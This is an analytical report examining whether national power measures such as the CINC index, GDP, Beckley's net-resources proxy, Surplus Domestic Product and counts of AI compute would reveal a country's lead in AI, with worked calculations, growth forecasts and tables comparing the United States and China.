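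Giving energy a larger weight would make the index only slightly more sensitive to a lead in AI. If energy made up half the index instead of a sixth, hosting all the world's data centres would add less than 0.4 points to a state's score, even if they ran on gas. No set of weights could distinguish a data centre that runs excellent models from one that runs poor ones, because both use the same amount of electricity.

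### Would an AI lead show up eventually?

A defender of CINC can reply that a state can't run millions of copies of a model without chips, buildings, power stations and money, so a big enough lead in AI would eventually show up in energy use, steel production and military spending. The Correlates of War Project uses similar reasoning about farmland, climate and natural resources, which it leaves out of the index partly because the existing components already reflect them to a considerable extent.

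The history of steam power supports this. Coal was the main source of energy in the project's data for every state before the First World War. A country that led in steam power burned more coal and made more iron, so an index of coal and iron would have registered its lead without a separate entry for steam engines.

AI's spending and electricity use are also starting to look industrial. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) reports that the capital spending of five technology companies now exceeds global investment in oil and gas production. The IEA expected these companies to raise it by a further 75 percent in 2026. Data centres' electricity use grew by 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand grew by 3 percent.

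Whether CINC would register this depends on how large the build-out becomes. Take a gain of one point as the test, which would raise the invented state's score from 11.7 to 12.7 percent. If the gain came from energy alone, the state's share of world energy use would have to rise from 16 to 22 percent. With *x* as the extra energy in exajoules and the rest of the world's use unchanged,

**(96 + x) ÷ (600 + x) = 0.22, so x ≈ 46**

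That is about half of what the United States uses for all purposes. It would supply data centres with 26 times the electricity that all the world's data centres used in 2025 if they ran on hydroelectric power, or 11 times if they ran on gas. The IEA expects the world's data centres to use about 950 TWh in 2030, roughly twice the 2025 figure and slightly more than Japan's entire electricity consumption. If their use kept growing by 17 percent a year and all the growth took place in this one state, it would gain the point in 16 years with gas or 21 years with hydroelectric power.

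A wider industrial expansion would reach that point sooner. The next table assumes that the state's population and army stay the same size and that the rest of the world doesn't grow.

| Growth in the state's output or spending | Score if steel and energy grow | Score if military spending grows too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| 10% | 12.0% | 12.3% |
| 25% | 12.4% | 13.2% |
| 100% | 14.2% | 17.0% |

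Without higher military spending, a state's steel production and energy consumption would each have to grow by about 36 percent to add a point to its score. If AI led to explosive growth, with factories and power stations multiplying within a few years, CINC would register it, so the defence is right about that case. But the state would have to grow faster than the others. A boom that raised steel, energy and military spending by the same proportion everywhere would leave each state's share unchanged.

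The comparison with steam also has a weakness, which is that AI may become more efficient much faster. Steam engines improved over decades, so coal use remained a tolerable guide to the work they did. If the power needed for an AI task really falls tenfold in a year, a state that was a year ahead could get far more work than its rival from the same electricity. The defence works best for a state that has more compute than its rivals. It gives much less reason to expect CINC to register better models, or an army and civil service that use the same models more skilfully, since these may need no extra steel or power.

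Even a huge build-out would take years to affect the index. The project takes its energy figures from a United Nations database that runs about three years behind. If a state doubled its energy use and steel output by 2030, and the index still had the current edition's four-year delay, the increase would first appear in the state's CINC score in about 2034.

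## Would GDP show the advantage, and how soon?

GDP can rise if people pay to use a better AI model, even if the model requires no extra steel or soldiers. GDP could therefore register some AI advantages that CINC cannot. It is also much more up to date, since most large countries publish it every quarter.

### What GDP records when a country builds and uses AI

The US national accounts, the official statistics used to calculate GDP, have no separate line for AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) explains that anyone measuring AI's contribution to US growth has to infer it from broad categories such as software, computers and power facilities. These categories also include a lot of spending unrelated to AI.

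AI enters GDP first as investment. When a company builds a data centre, the building, cooling equipment and chips all count as investment straight away. Statisticians then subtract imports, because GDP covers only what a country produces. If a data centre costs $10 billion, including $6 billion for imported servers, investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion.

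The estimated contribution of technology investment to US growth depends heavily on whether imports are subtracted. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) put the contribution to annualised growth in the first quarter of 2025 at more than 1 percentage point before subtracting technology imports, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. Over the first nine months of the year, the net contribution was about a fifth of all growth. Gizmodo reports estimates for 2025 that are much further apart, in large part because economists treat imports differently. The Harvard economist Jason Furman attributed 92 percent of growth in the first half to information processing equipment and software, while Goldman Sachs's chief economist put AI investment's contribution for the year at "basically zero".

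GDP subtracts imports because it measures production. This is a problem when GDP is used to measure strength, because imported chips can run whatever the importing country's companies or government want. A state could import an enormous stock of compute with little immediate effect on its own GDP, while the GDP of the countries that made the servers rose.

Sales of AI services come next, counted at the price customers pay. A consumer's chatbot subscription adds directly to GDP, as does a foreign company's rental of a domestic data centre. If a carmaker pays $10 million for an AI service, the AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $10 million, but the carmaker's contribution falls by the same amount because its costs have risen. GDP then rises only if the carmaker produces more, or if workers it no longer needs produce something elsewhere.

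These sales can follow investment quickly. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and that cloud companies charge between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one. At those prices, a fully used data centre would earn back its cost within a year, so its sales could soon add about as much to GDP as its construction did. That depends on rental prices staying near this level as more data centres open, which is far from certain.

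Productivity gains in the rest of the economy usually come much later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, attributes much of the productivity growth of the 1990s to investments in technology made in the 1970s and 1980s.

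### Why GDP would understate an AI advantage

Suppose AI companies sold $10 billion of work last year. If they cut the price by 90 percent this year and customers buy five times as much work, sales still fall to $5 billion.

Statisticians try to correct for this by calculating real GDP, which removes the effect of price changes. If their price index falls as much as the price does, real output rises fivefold. If the index falls by only 50 percent, they will conclude that output hasn't changed. A good index is hard to build because the product keeps changing. AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text, but Soto and colleagues note that a better model may cost more per token and need fewer tokens for the same task. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that the price of AI falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the model, so an error in the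 index could be very large.

Even a perfect index would give AI a small weight while people spend little on it. If AI services make up 0.5 percent of GDP and the amount of work they do doubles, real GDP rises by about 0.5 percent. A free chatbot has no price, so it gets no weight except through the advertising that pays for it.

GDP also leaves out much of the work that firms do to make AI useful, such as redesigning jobs and retraining staff. In 2021, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the consequence as the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year. If it takes ten of them off production to reorganise the firm around AI, output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, though the firm has also built something valuable that the accounts omit. The next year all 100 workers return to production and make 120 units. Measured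 productivity rises by a third, which exaggerates the improvement because the accounts left out the earlier investment.

If one of two equal states reorganises its economy around AI and the other does nothing, the first may have the lower GDP for a while, as in a J-curve. However, the J-curve can also be used to excuse a technology that disappoints. Soto and colleagues find that US industries more exposed to AI have had faster productivity growth, but that the trend hasn't changed much. Those figures could come from a country at the bottom of a J-curve or from one where AI isn't very useful.

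Most government services have no market price, so statisticians usually value them at what they cost to provide. If AI lets a tax office with a budget of $1 billion handle twice as many cases, the office's contribution to GDP stays at $1 billion. If the office handles the same number of cases with half the staff and half the budget, its contribution falls to $500 million. Some statistical agencies count pupils taught or operations performed instead, but armies have no obvious output to count because they spend most of their time not fighting.

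A military model that can break into a rival's electricity grid therefore adds to GDP only the cost of the chips, power and staff behind it. A failed model that cost the same would add just as much. Companies can also keep a model for their own use, which leaves no sales to count.

The history of computing suggests that GDP could seriously understate an advantage in AI. The Council of Economic Advisers cites a 2010 study which found that information technology had raised US GDP by about 14 percent. Without that gain, GDP would be about an eighth lower, but an armed force without computers would be at far more than a one-eighth disadvantage against one that had them.

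### Wasted spending and misplaced output

GDP can also overstate an AI advantage, because it includes spending on new data centres whether or not they are used. If two countries each spend $100 billion on domestically made data centres and only one finds a use for them, the spending initially raises GDP by the same amount in both.

The need to replace chips adds to the problem. If AI chips last four years, a country with $400 billion worth of them has to buy about $100 billion worth every year to maintain its stock. GDP includes those purchases, less imports, because it is a gross measure and doesn't subtract depreciation. For this reason, Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over the long run. They also think older chips can stay useful for less demanding work, which would slow the replacement.

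The Council of Economic Advisers reads too much into the investment figures. It reports that AI-related investment raised US GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3 percent in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest estimates of AI's effect over ten years. But those estimates mostly concern productivity, and a building boom can add to GDP for a few quarters even if productivity doesn't rise. The Council also doesn't mention subtracting imports. Carpinelli and colleagues subtracted them and got about 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points for the same two quarters.

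Output and profits can also end up in different countries. GDP counts production where it takes place, so an American company's data centre in Norway adds to Norway's GDP even if the profits go to American shareholders. Gross national income instead counts income in the country where its owners live. Companies can distort both measures by shifting profits between countries through the prices one subsidiary charges another. In 2015 Ireland's recorded GDP grew by about a quarter, largely because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents there.

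AI companies could do this easily, since they can register the rights to a model almost anywhere. Carpinelli and colleagues say it is unclear how the location of American companies' data centres relates to where those companies report revenue and profit. Chips raise a similar difficulty. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has them made in Asia, so US GDP will be too low if the income from the design work isn't fully recorded as an export.

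### How quickly would a gap open?

Take two economies of equal size. If the leader grows at a rate *g* and its rival at a rate *h*, the ratio between them after *t* years is

**((1 + g) ÷ (1 + h))ᵗ**

If two countries start with equal GDP and the leader's grows 3 percent a year while the other's grows 2 percent, the leader's GDP will be 5 percent larger after five years and twice as large after 71. If the leader's grows 30 percent a year instead, it will be 27 percent larger after one year and twice as large after three.

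Forecasters disagree about which of these cases is closer to the truth. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, which range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points.

The lowest comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. He starts with the 20 percent of tasks in the US economy that AI could affect and assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. AI saves 27 percent of labour costs on each automated task, and labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of such work. Multiplying these together gives the total gain in productivity:

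**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7 percent over ten years**

The result depends heavily on the inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses the same framework but assumes that automation is profitable wherever AI can do the task. It also uses a different estimate of the saving, based on experiments with professionals in which each year of progress in frontier models cut task time by 8 percent. The estimated gain is about 20 percent over ten years, nearly 30 times Acemoglu's. Neither calculation includes AI speeding up scientific research.

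The highest forecasts come from models in which AI eventually does most or all human work. In Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's model, growth is about 18 percent a year if full automation arrives within 20 years. GATE, a model from the research organisation Epoch AI, projects world growth of 30 percent a year by 2035. Ege Erdil, its lead author, says he doesn't expect average US growth that fast over the next ten years.

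The next table applies some of these rates to a country whose rival starts at the same size, grows at 2 percent and gains nothing from AI. A real rival would have some AI too, so the gaps would probably be smaller.

| Leader's annual growth | Where the rate comes from | Leader's GDP as a multiple of its rival's after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.07% | Acemoglu's estimate added to 2% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
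| 3.5% | Goldman Sachs's estimate added to 2% | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| 18% | Korinek and Suh | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 30% | GATE | 3.4 | 11.3 |

Very capable AI might not put a country in the lower half of this table. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks, did them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, and ran robots that could help in any home or factory in the world. The economists' median forecast for US growth was 3.5 percent a year in this scenario, against 2.5 percent in the world they expect. They gave the scenario a 14 percent chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, which has the same title.

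If the economists are right, a country could be the only one with such systems for five years and still have a GDP just 8 percent larger than its rival's. The forecast seems low, because machines could build more machines, but regulation and slow adoption could hold growth down. Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree about long-run growth mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, rather than about how fast AI will improve. So even someone who knew exactly how good a country's AI was would have trouble predicting its GDP, and it would be no easier to infer from its GDP how good its AI was.

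### Delays and revisions

The first estimate of US GDP appears about a month after each quarter ends, but more detailed figures take longer. When Carpinelli and colleagues finished their paper in January 2026, the US government had not yet published GDP by industry for the third quarter of 2025.

The figures also change after publication. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) puts annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2026 at 2.1 percent, with AI investment contributing about 0.73 points after subtracting imports. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* (2026) cites the same Federal Reserve economists but puts growth at 1.6 percent and AI's contribution at 0.63 points. A revision may explain the half-point difference in growth, which is equal to most of AI's estimated contribution.

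Comparing countries introduces larger errors. A currency can easily move by 8 percent in a year, enough to hide the whole five-year gap in the economists' scenario. Purchasing power parities avoid that problem but rely on international price surveys held only every few years, and the 2021 results came out in 2024. In the meantime, statisticians extrapolate from older prices, which is risky for a product whose price may fall by 90 percent in a year.

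GDP would not show a modest AI advantage, because the difference in GDP would be smaller than the measurement error. It would also not show a sudden advantage. If a state acquired a much better model in January and used it to break into a rival's military networks in March, the first-quarter figures would appear in late April and show nothing unusual.

An explosive advantage in AI would be hard to miss in GDP once growth took off. Growth of 30 percent a year is nearly 7 percent a quarter, far more than any normal revision to the GDP figures. But the advantage would show up late, because after developing the AI, a country would have to put it to work and build the factories and power stations that turn its abilities into output. Until then, its GDP would look ordinary even though it already had the AI.

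### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI will cause a second Great Divergence, like the first, in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. It finds that the United States leads on most measures of AI investment, performance and adoption, with China second and the European Union third.

The Council's evidence that countries' GDPs will diverge is thin. It lists estimates of AI's long-run effect on GDP that range from about 1 percent to more than 45 percent, but most are for the United States alone or for the whole world, so they don't show how far one country would pull ahead of another. It also cites a Microsoft report that found the best models of seven countries were within 11 months of one another. It mostly leaves out artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual tasks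 people can, although it acknowledges that such AI would lead to explosive growth.

Tom Davidson considers the case that the Council sets aside, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he describes as speculative. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can turn output into more workers, which produce more output and so still more workers. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

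**Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)**

where Y₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the size of the economy, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. The next table shows what this does to two economies that don't trade or copy each other's technology. In both columns the larger one begins by growing at 4 percent a year.

| Years | Larger economy as a multiple of the smaller, if it starts twice as large | If it starts with 51% of their combined output |
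|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.20 |
| 24 | 26 | 2.0 |

The equation gives infinite output in year 25, so something would have to slow growth before then. GDP could show the advantage late. In the last column, the larger economy is only a fifth ahead after 20 years but twice as large after 24.

One objection Davidson considers is that, if countries trade, the size of the trading bloc matters rather than the size of any one country. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To prevent that, a country or bloc would need more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from about 25 percent to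 73 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

But no country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. Davidson replies that a leader could end its dependence on other countries gradually, or accept a temporary loss of output. If a sudden break in trade reduced every country's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of the world's output.

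Davidson takes copying more seriously. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, which helps explain why Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any model sold to the public, and they can take apart any robot they buy. To stop this, a government would have to block sales that its own companies were competing to make. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing export controls on AI chips.

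A bloc that leaves everyone else behind might also split later, with the larger part leaving the smaller behind. Davidson finds this worry less convincing, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and a single country's government could prevent a split.

If such a race began, shares of world GDP would be central to its outcome, but they could mislead while it was under way. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to do much of its work abroad, for example by showing workers in German factories how to build robots. The factories' output would count towards Germany's GDP. If the American government banned companies from selling AI services abroad to protect its lead, American GDP would fall at first, even though the ban was meant to increase the country's share of world output later.

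## Does subtracting a country's costs solve the problem?

GDP counts the grain a country's farmers eat and the police who keep order in its cities, though the government can't use either against a rival. In *The Power of Nations*, Beckley therefore argues that a country's strength lies in its net resources, which are what remains after subtracting such costs. If AI cuts those costs, a net measure might register an advantage that GDP misses.

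### Production, welfare and security costs

Beckley divides costs into three kinds. Production costs are what a country uses up or damages in making things, including raw materials and clean air. Welfare costs are what it spends on food, health care, schooling and other things that keep people alive and able to work. Security costs are what it spends on policing its citizens and protecting them from foreign enemies.

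Population is both an asset and a burden in this theory, while CINC counts it only as an asset. An extra person can work, pay taxes and serve in the army, but also eats, falls ill, grows old and needs protection.

Beckley uses GDP per person to stand in for these costs in the net proxy because he treats it as a sign of efficiency. A country that produces a lot per person probably wastes less in production and has more left after it meets basic needs. It also probably has the educated people and competent organisations that make an army effective. The formula keeps total GDP as well, because efficiency alone doesn't make a country powerful. Luxembourg, for example, has a high GDP per person but is not a great power. The economic historian Paul Bairoch, whom Fisunoglu and colleagues quote, had already written in 1976 that the volume of a nation's output does not by itself express its economic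 strength.

Beckley mainly disputes the belief that China is overtaking the United States, most fully in *Unrivaled* (2018). Christopher Layne summarises his argument in the introduction to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, an exchange between Beckley and three reviewers. Beckley argues that inefficient growth and the cost of caring for a fifth of the world's people use up most of what China produces.

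### Japan and China in the 1930s

One of Beckley's historical cases is the rivalry between Japan and China. The economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates put China's GDP in 1937 at about 1.8 times Japan's and its population at about seven times Japan's. GDP therefore favoured China, but the net proxy favoured Japan:

**Japan's score ÷ China's score = (1 ÷ 1.8)² × 7 ≈ 2.2**

Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, launched a full-scale invasion of China in 1937, and by the end of 1938 held Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Wuhan. The three costs help explain how the smaller economy could do this. Most Chinese people were farmers who ate much of what they grew, so the government had little to tax. It also had to spend part of its revenue fighting Communists and regional warlords. Japan produced about four times as much per person, and its factories could build warships and aircraft that China had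 to buy abroad.

The proxy correctly indicated who would win the battles of 1937 and 1938, but Japan never won the war. China's government retreated inland and kept fighting, and its huge population let it replace armies that a smaller country could not have replaced. Large Japanese forces were still in China when Japan surrendered in 1945, after the United States had defeated it. The proxy counts population only as a burden, so it leaves out the reason China could hold out.

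### What AI would do to the net proxy

AI systems can add output without adding people to feed, educate and protect. The proxy equals GDP squared divided by population, so it rises faster than GDP when output grows and population does not.

| Change in the country | Change in GDP | Change in the net proxy |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles output; population stays the same | ×2 | ×4 |
| Output and population both double | ×2 | ×2 |
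| AI raises output by 10%; population stays the same | +10% | +21% |
| Output and population both rise by 10% | +10% | +10% |
| AI gives the armed forces an advantage that GDP misses | None | None |

This is the reverse of CINC, which would rise if 50 million workers immigrated but not if AI systems did the same work.

Squaring GDP also makes a gap open sooner. If two countries start equal and their populations don't change, the ratio of their net proxies after five years equals the ratio of their GDPs after ten. In the scenario where economists expected very capable AI to make the leader's GDP 8 percent larger after five years, the leader's net proxy would be about a sixth larger.

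But the proxy also squares errors, so the advantage would be no easier to tell from noise than before. An 8 percent rise in a country's currency would raise its score by 17 percent at market exchange rates. The revision that raised Nigeria's GDP by 89 percent multiplied its net proxy by 3.6.

The net proxy gives extra credit for high output per person on the assumption that it indicates low costs. That was reasonable when people did nearly all the work, because most of the cost of maintaining a workforce was food, housing and schooling. AI systems instead need chips and electricity, which don't add to the population. Suppose a country with a GDP of $20 trillion expands its use of AI until GDP reaches $22 trillion, but $1 trillion of the increase consists of domestically made chips that replace worn-out ones. After subtracting the replacement chips, the country has gained only 5 percent, yet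 its net proxy rises by 21 percent, just as it would if the chips never wore out.

High output per person may also stop being a sign of general competence. Qatar produces a great deal per person because it has gas, so that figure is a poor guide to the strength of its army. The same might be true of a country that earned a large share of its income from a few data centres, though unlike gas, the models in those data centres could also be used to plan the country's defence.

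The proxy's treatment of people becomes stranger as AI raises average output, because an extra person must then produce more to raise the score. If population grows by 1 percent and GDP by *g* percent, the proxy changes by about 2*g* − 1 percent, so an extra person raises the score only by producing more than half the national average. Average output per person in the United States was about $86,000 in 2024, so a newcomer who added $40,000 of output lowered the country's score. If AI then doubled GDP, the newcomer would have to add more than $86,000 to raise it. The formula would give this result whatever people cost to support, although they might really become a net burden in an economy that ran mostly on machines.

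### Costs that AI would cut or add

Unlike a complete balance sheet, which would list every saving and new expense, the net proxy would register only those that changed GDP or population, and it would sometimes count them in the wrong direction.

| Effect of AI | On a full balance sheet | In the net proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Government offices do the same work with fewer staff | Lower labour costs | Falls, unless the staff produce something elsewhere |
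| Cameras and software let a state keep order with fewer police | Lower security costs | Falls, unless the police produce something elsewhere |
| Machines replace soldiers in dangerous work | Fewer deaths and fewer disability pensions | Rises if those who survive produce more than half the average |
| AI chips wear out | Higher production costs | Rises if the country makes the replacements; no change if it imports them |
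| Power stations burn more of the country's own gas | Less gas left and more pollution | Subtracts neither |
| People lose their jobs and need support | Higher welfare costs | No direct change, because benefit payments are not output |
| The government hires people to defend networks against AI-assisted attacks | Higher security costs | Rises if they would otherwise be out of work |

The errors on security matter most for a measure of power. Suppose a state spends 1 percent of GDP on internal security, and AI lets it keep the same order for half the money. Because GDP counts policing at cost, GDP falls by 0.5 percent and the proxy by 1 percent until the former police officers find other work. If a rival's hacking then forces the state to hire the same number of unemployed people to guard its networks, the proxy recovers. An attack would therefore have raised the state's measured power after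 a gain in efficiency had lowered it.

This could distort the comparison with China in particular. Beckley counts China's internal security costs among its great weaknesses. Mauro Gilli, one of the reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, describes China's use of cameras and facial recognition to punish people who break minor rules. If such systems made repression cheaper, they would shrink a liability that is central to Beckley's argument without raising China's net proxy. (Gilli himself doubts that China gains from them overall, because he thinks a society that punishes rule-breakers will also produce fewer innovators.)

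A full balance sheet would be better in principle, but someone has to decide what to include. Emma Ashford, another reviewer, points out that Beckley counts domestic security costs against China but leaves out the US National Guard's domestic costs, because state governments pay them. He also leaves out a separate fund that paid for American wars. She notes a case in which United Nations and World Bank figures led to opposite conclusions about China's natural resources. AI would add more such choices. For example, a technology company's spending on guarding its models from foreign spies is a security cost for the nation, but no defence budget includes it.

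### Subtracting the cost of subsistence

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a simpler net measure in 2020. Surplus Domestic Product (SDP) subtracts from GDP only what people need to survive, and treats the rest as income a state could spend on weapons or anything else. The threshold is $3 per person per day, in 2011 dollars at purchasing power parity:

**SDP = GDP − ($3 × 365 × population)**

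An extra person raises this measure if they produce more than $1,095 a year, or $3 a day. Fisunoglu and colleagues note that this is more than the $1.90 a day the World Bank used as its absolute poverty line. It is still a very low estimate of what a person costs a modern state, because it leaves out Beckley's security costs and nearly all spending on schools, hospitals and pensions.

Some evidence supports SDP. *Bread Before Guns*, PoliSciData's summary of the article that introduced the measure, describes a test of the theory that states decide how much to arm based on the distribution of power resources. The evidence for the theory was mixed when the researchers measured those resources with GDP and strong when they used SDP. This is a good reason to think governments care about surplus income, but it doesn't show that SDP predicts who wins.

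Fisunoglu and colleagues find little difference between SDP and GDP for the great powers. The two measures have a correlation of 0.98 and show China overtaking the United States at about the same time. They also object to the assumption that poor societies can't mobilise people effectively, pointing out that North Vietnam defeated South Vietnam despite being far poorer.

Fisunoglu and colleagues prefer to multiply GDP by a measure of political capacity, which combines life expectancy with how close a government comes to collecting as much tax as it could, given features of its economy such as mining, farming and exports. On the resulting measure, China approached parity with the United States around 2019. One advantage for studying AI is that a country's score would rise if AI helped its tax office catch evaders, even if GDP did not rise. But they designed the measure themselves, and they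 judge its accuracy mainly by whether its account of the last 40 years looks right.

SDP would do little to reveal an AI advantage in a rich country. If AI raised American GDP by 10 percent and the population stayed the same, SDP would rise by 10.2 percent.

### The United States and China on three measures

In 2024 the United States had a GDP of about $29.2 trillion and 340 million people. China had 1.41 billion people and a GDP of about $18.7 trillion at market exchange rates, or $38.2 trillion at purchasing power parity. American consumer prices rose by about 40 percent between 2011 and 2024, so the SDP threshold is about $4.20 a day in 2024 dollars. The next table gives China's score as a percentage of the American score.

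| Measure | At purchasing power parity | At market exchange rates |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 131% | 64% |
| Surplus Domestic Product | 126% | 62% |
| Net proxy | 41% | 10% |

(For SDP at market rates, the calculation first finds China's surplus at purchasing power parity and then converts it at the same ratio as its GDP.)

GDP and SDP nearly agree because subsistence at $4.20 a day takes up only about 6 percent of China's output and 2 percent of America's. The net proxy differs so much because it divides by population, and China has about four times as many people as America.

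One way to compare the last two measures is to ask how high the subsistence threshold would have to be for SDP to match the net proxy. With *c* as the yearly cost per person in thousands of dollars, at purchasing power parity,

**(38.2 − 1.41c) ÷ (29.2 − 0.34c) = 0.41, so c ≈ 21**

That is about $57 a day per person and would use up roughly three-quarters of China's output, which fits Beckley's claim that costs consume most of what China produces. SDP subtracts 6 percent. The true figure is probably somewhere between the two. China clearly spends much more than $4.20 a day per person on things it can't do without, but in an emergency its government could redirect some of the money that the proxy subtracts.

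The choice of prices makes almost as much difference as the choice between measures. Moving from market exchange rates to purchasing power parity doubles China's GDP, which quadruples its net proxy. Purchasing power parity is better for valuing soldiers' pay and ships built at home, while market rates are better for valuing imported chips.

### How much should output per person count?

Kitchen's complaint about arbitrary weights applies to the net proxy as well as to CINC. The proxy is one member of a family of formulas:

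**score = GDP × (GDP per person)ᵃ**

If *a* is 0, the score is GDP, and if *a* is 1, it is the net proxy, which gives total output and output per person equal weight. Beckley's theory implies that *a* should be more than 0, but not that it should be exactly 1. The next table uses the same figures for 2024, at purchasing power parity.

| Value of *a* | China's score as a share of America's | Effect of a 10% gain in GDP from AI |
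|---|---|---|
| 0 (GDP) | 131% | +10% |
| 0.5 | 73% | +15% |
| 1 (net proxy) | 41% | +21% |
| 2 | 13% | +33% |

The two countries are level when *a* is about 0.23. The 21 percent gain from AI therefore comes from the formula and is not an estimate of how much AI adds to a country's power.

The best defence of the proxy is that it predicted the winners of past wars and disputes more often than GDP did, which suggests that counting output per person helps. But comparing *a* = 0 (GDP) with *a* = 1 (the proxy) can't show that 1 is better than 0.5. The comparison also relies on conflicts in which people did nearly all the work.

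Ashford objects instead that the proxy leaves out factors Beckley himself considers important, including human capital, investment flows and security costs. She grants that it seems to perform better than GDP or CINC, but doesn't find it a viable alternative. In his published reply, Beckley discusses other matters and doesn't defend the formula.

### The Soviet Union again

Joshua Shifrinson, the third reviewer in the H-Diplo/ISSF exchange, raises what may be the theory's most serious problem. By Beckley's own figures, the United States had nearly nine times the net resources of the Soviet Union, yet the two competed as superpowers for more than forty years. Shifrinson suspects that a state can be a great power once its resources pass some threshold, even if its costs are high. Germany and the Soviet Union both industrialised late and became great powers while often suppressing their people's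 welfare needs.

If he is right, a country's costs depend partly on what its government is willing not to pay for. A government whose citizens lost their jobs to AI could support them, or it could spend the money on more data centres and risk unrest. Two states with the same GDP, population and AI systems could therefore have very different resources to spare for a contest, at least for a few years.

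Beckley replies that China is much weaker than the Soviet Union was. He puts both economies at about 60 percent of the American one in dollars, but puts income per person at half the American level for the Soviet Union and only a fifth for China. The proxy multiplies the two figures, so the Soviet Union gets 30 percent of the American score and China 12 percent.

The Chinese and Soviet scores may not be comparable. The rouble had no free-market exchange rate, so Western economists generally estimated Soviet output by comparing purchasing power. Measured that way, China's score in 2024 was 41 percent of America's, which would make China a stronger rival than the Soviet Union ever was. The Soviet figure is also uncertain. If the Soviet economy was 40 percent of the size of America's, the upper limit given in Layne's summary of Shifrinson's review, the Soviet score falls from 30 percent of America's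 to about 14 percent.

### When a burden becomes an asset

Gilli's objection is the most relevant to AI. He argues that which features of a country count as assets depends on its technology, so forecasting power requires forecasting technology. He cites the chief of the Soviet general staff, who said in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers and that the Soviet Union could not make them widely available. Central planning had been less of a handicap when strength came from mass production.

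Gilli applies the same reasoning to China's ageing population, which Beckley counts as a weakness. If machines could do most work, a shrinking workforce might become an advantage, while a country with a growing population would have to find jobs or incomes for people the economy no longer needed. Gilli offers this as an illustration and says it may well be wrong.

The net proxy can partly account for this. If China's population fell by 10 percent and automation kept its GDP the same, its score would rise by 11 percent. But the proxy counts children, workers and pensioners equally. If the number of pensioners rose by as much as the number of workers fell, welfare costs would rise, but the score would not change as long as machines kept output the same.

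Beckley answers that the United States would probably gain from such a revolution. He reports that the United States produced three to six times as much value as China in AI, robotics, computing and other advanced industries, and that China relies more on low-skilled employment and its people had on average half as many years of schooling as Americans. His points were reasonable at the time, but the figures date from before ChatGPT. The points also address only which country AI would favour. A country could gain a great deal from AI without its net proxy rising if the gains didn't appear in GDP.

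## Would a count of AI computing capacity measure power better?

CINC and GDP register AI only through its effects on other quantities, such as steel output, military budgets or company sales. Counting the machines that AI runs on would be more direct. A state's compute stock is the total AI computing capacity that it hosts, owns or controls at a given date, and those three totals can differ a lot.

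One reason to count compute is that chips are physical. Someone has to make, ship, house and power them, and most of these steps leave records. Large installations are also hard to hide. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study of about 500 systems, reports that the largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus. It had 200,000 chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needed 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 households.

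Chips are scarce as well. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government therefore can't get a million more just by paying for them.

The number of chips a state has limits both how fast it can train models and how many copies it can run. A state with a tenth of its rival's chips would need ten times as long for the same training run, and the model might be out of date by the time training finished.

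In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power, partly because leads build on themselves. A company that gets its data centres running sooner can train better models, which bring in customers and money and help its researchers build the next generation.

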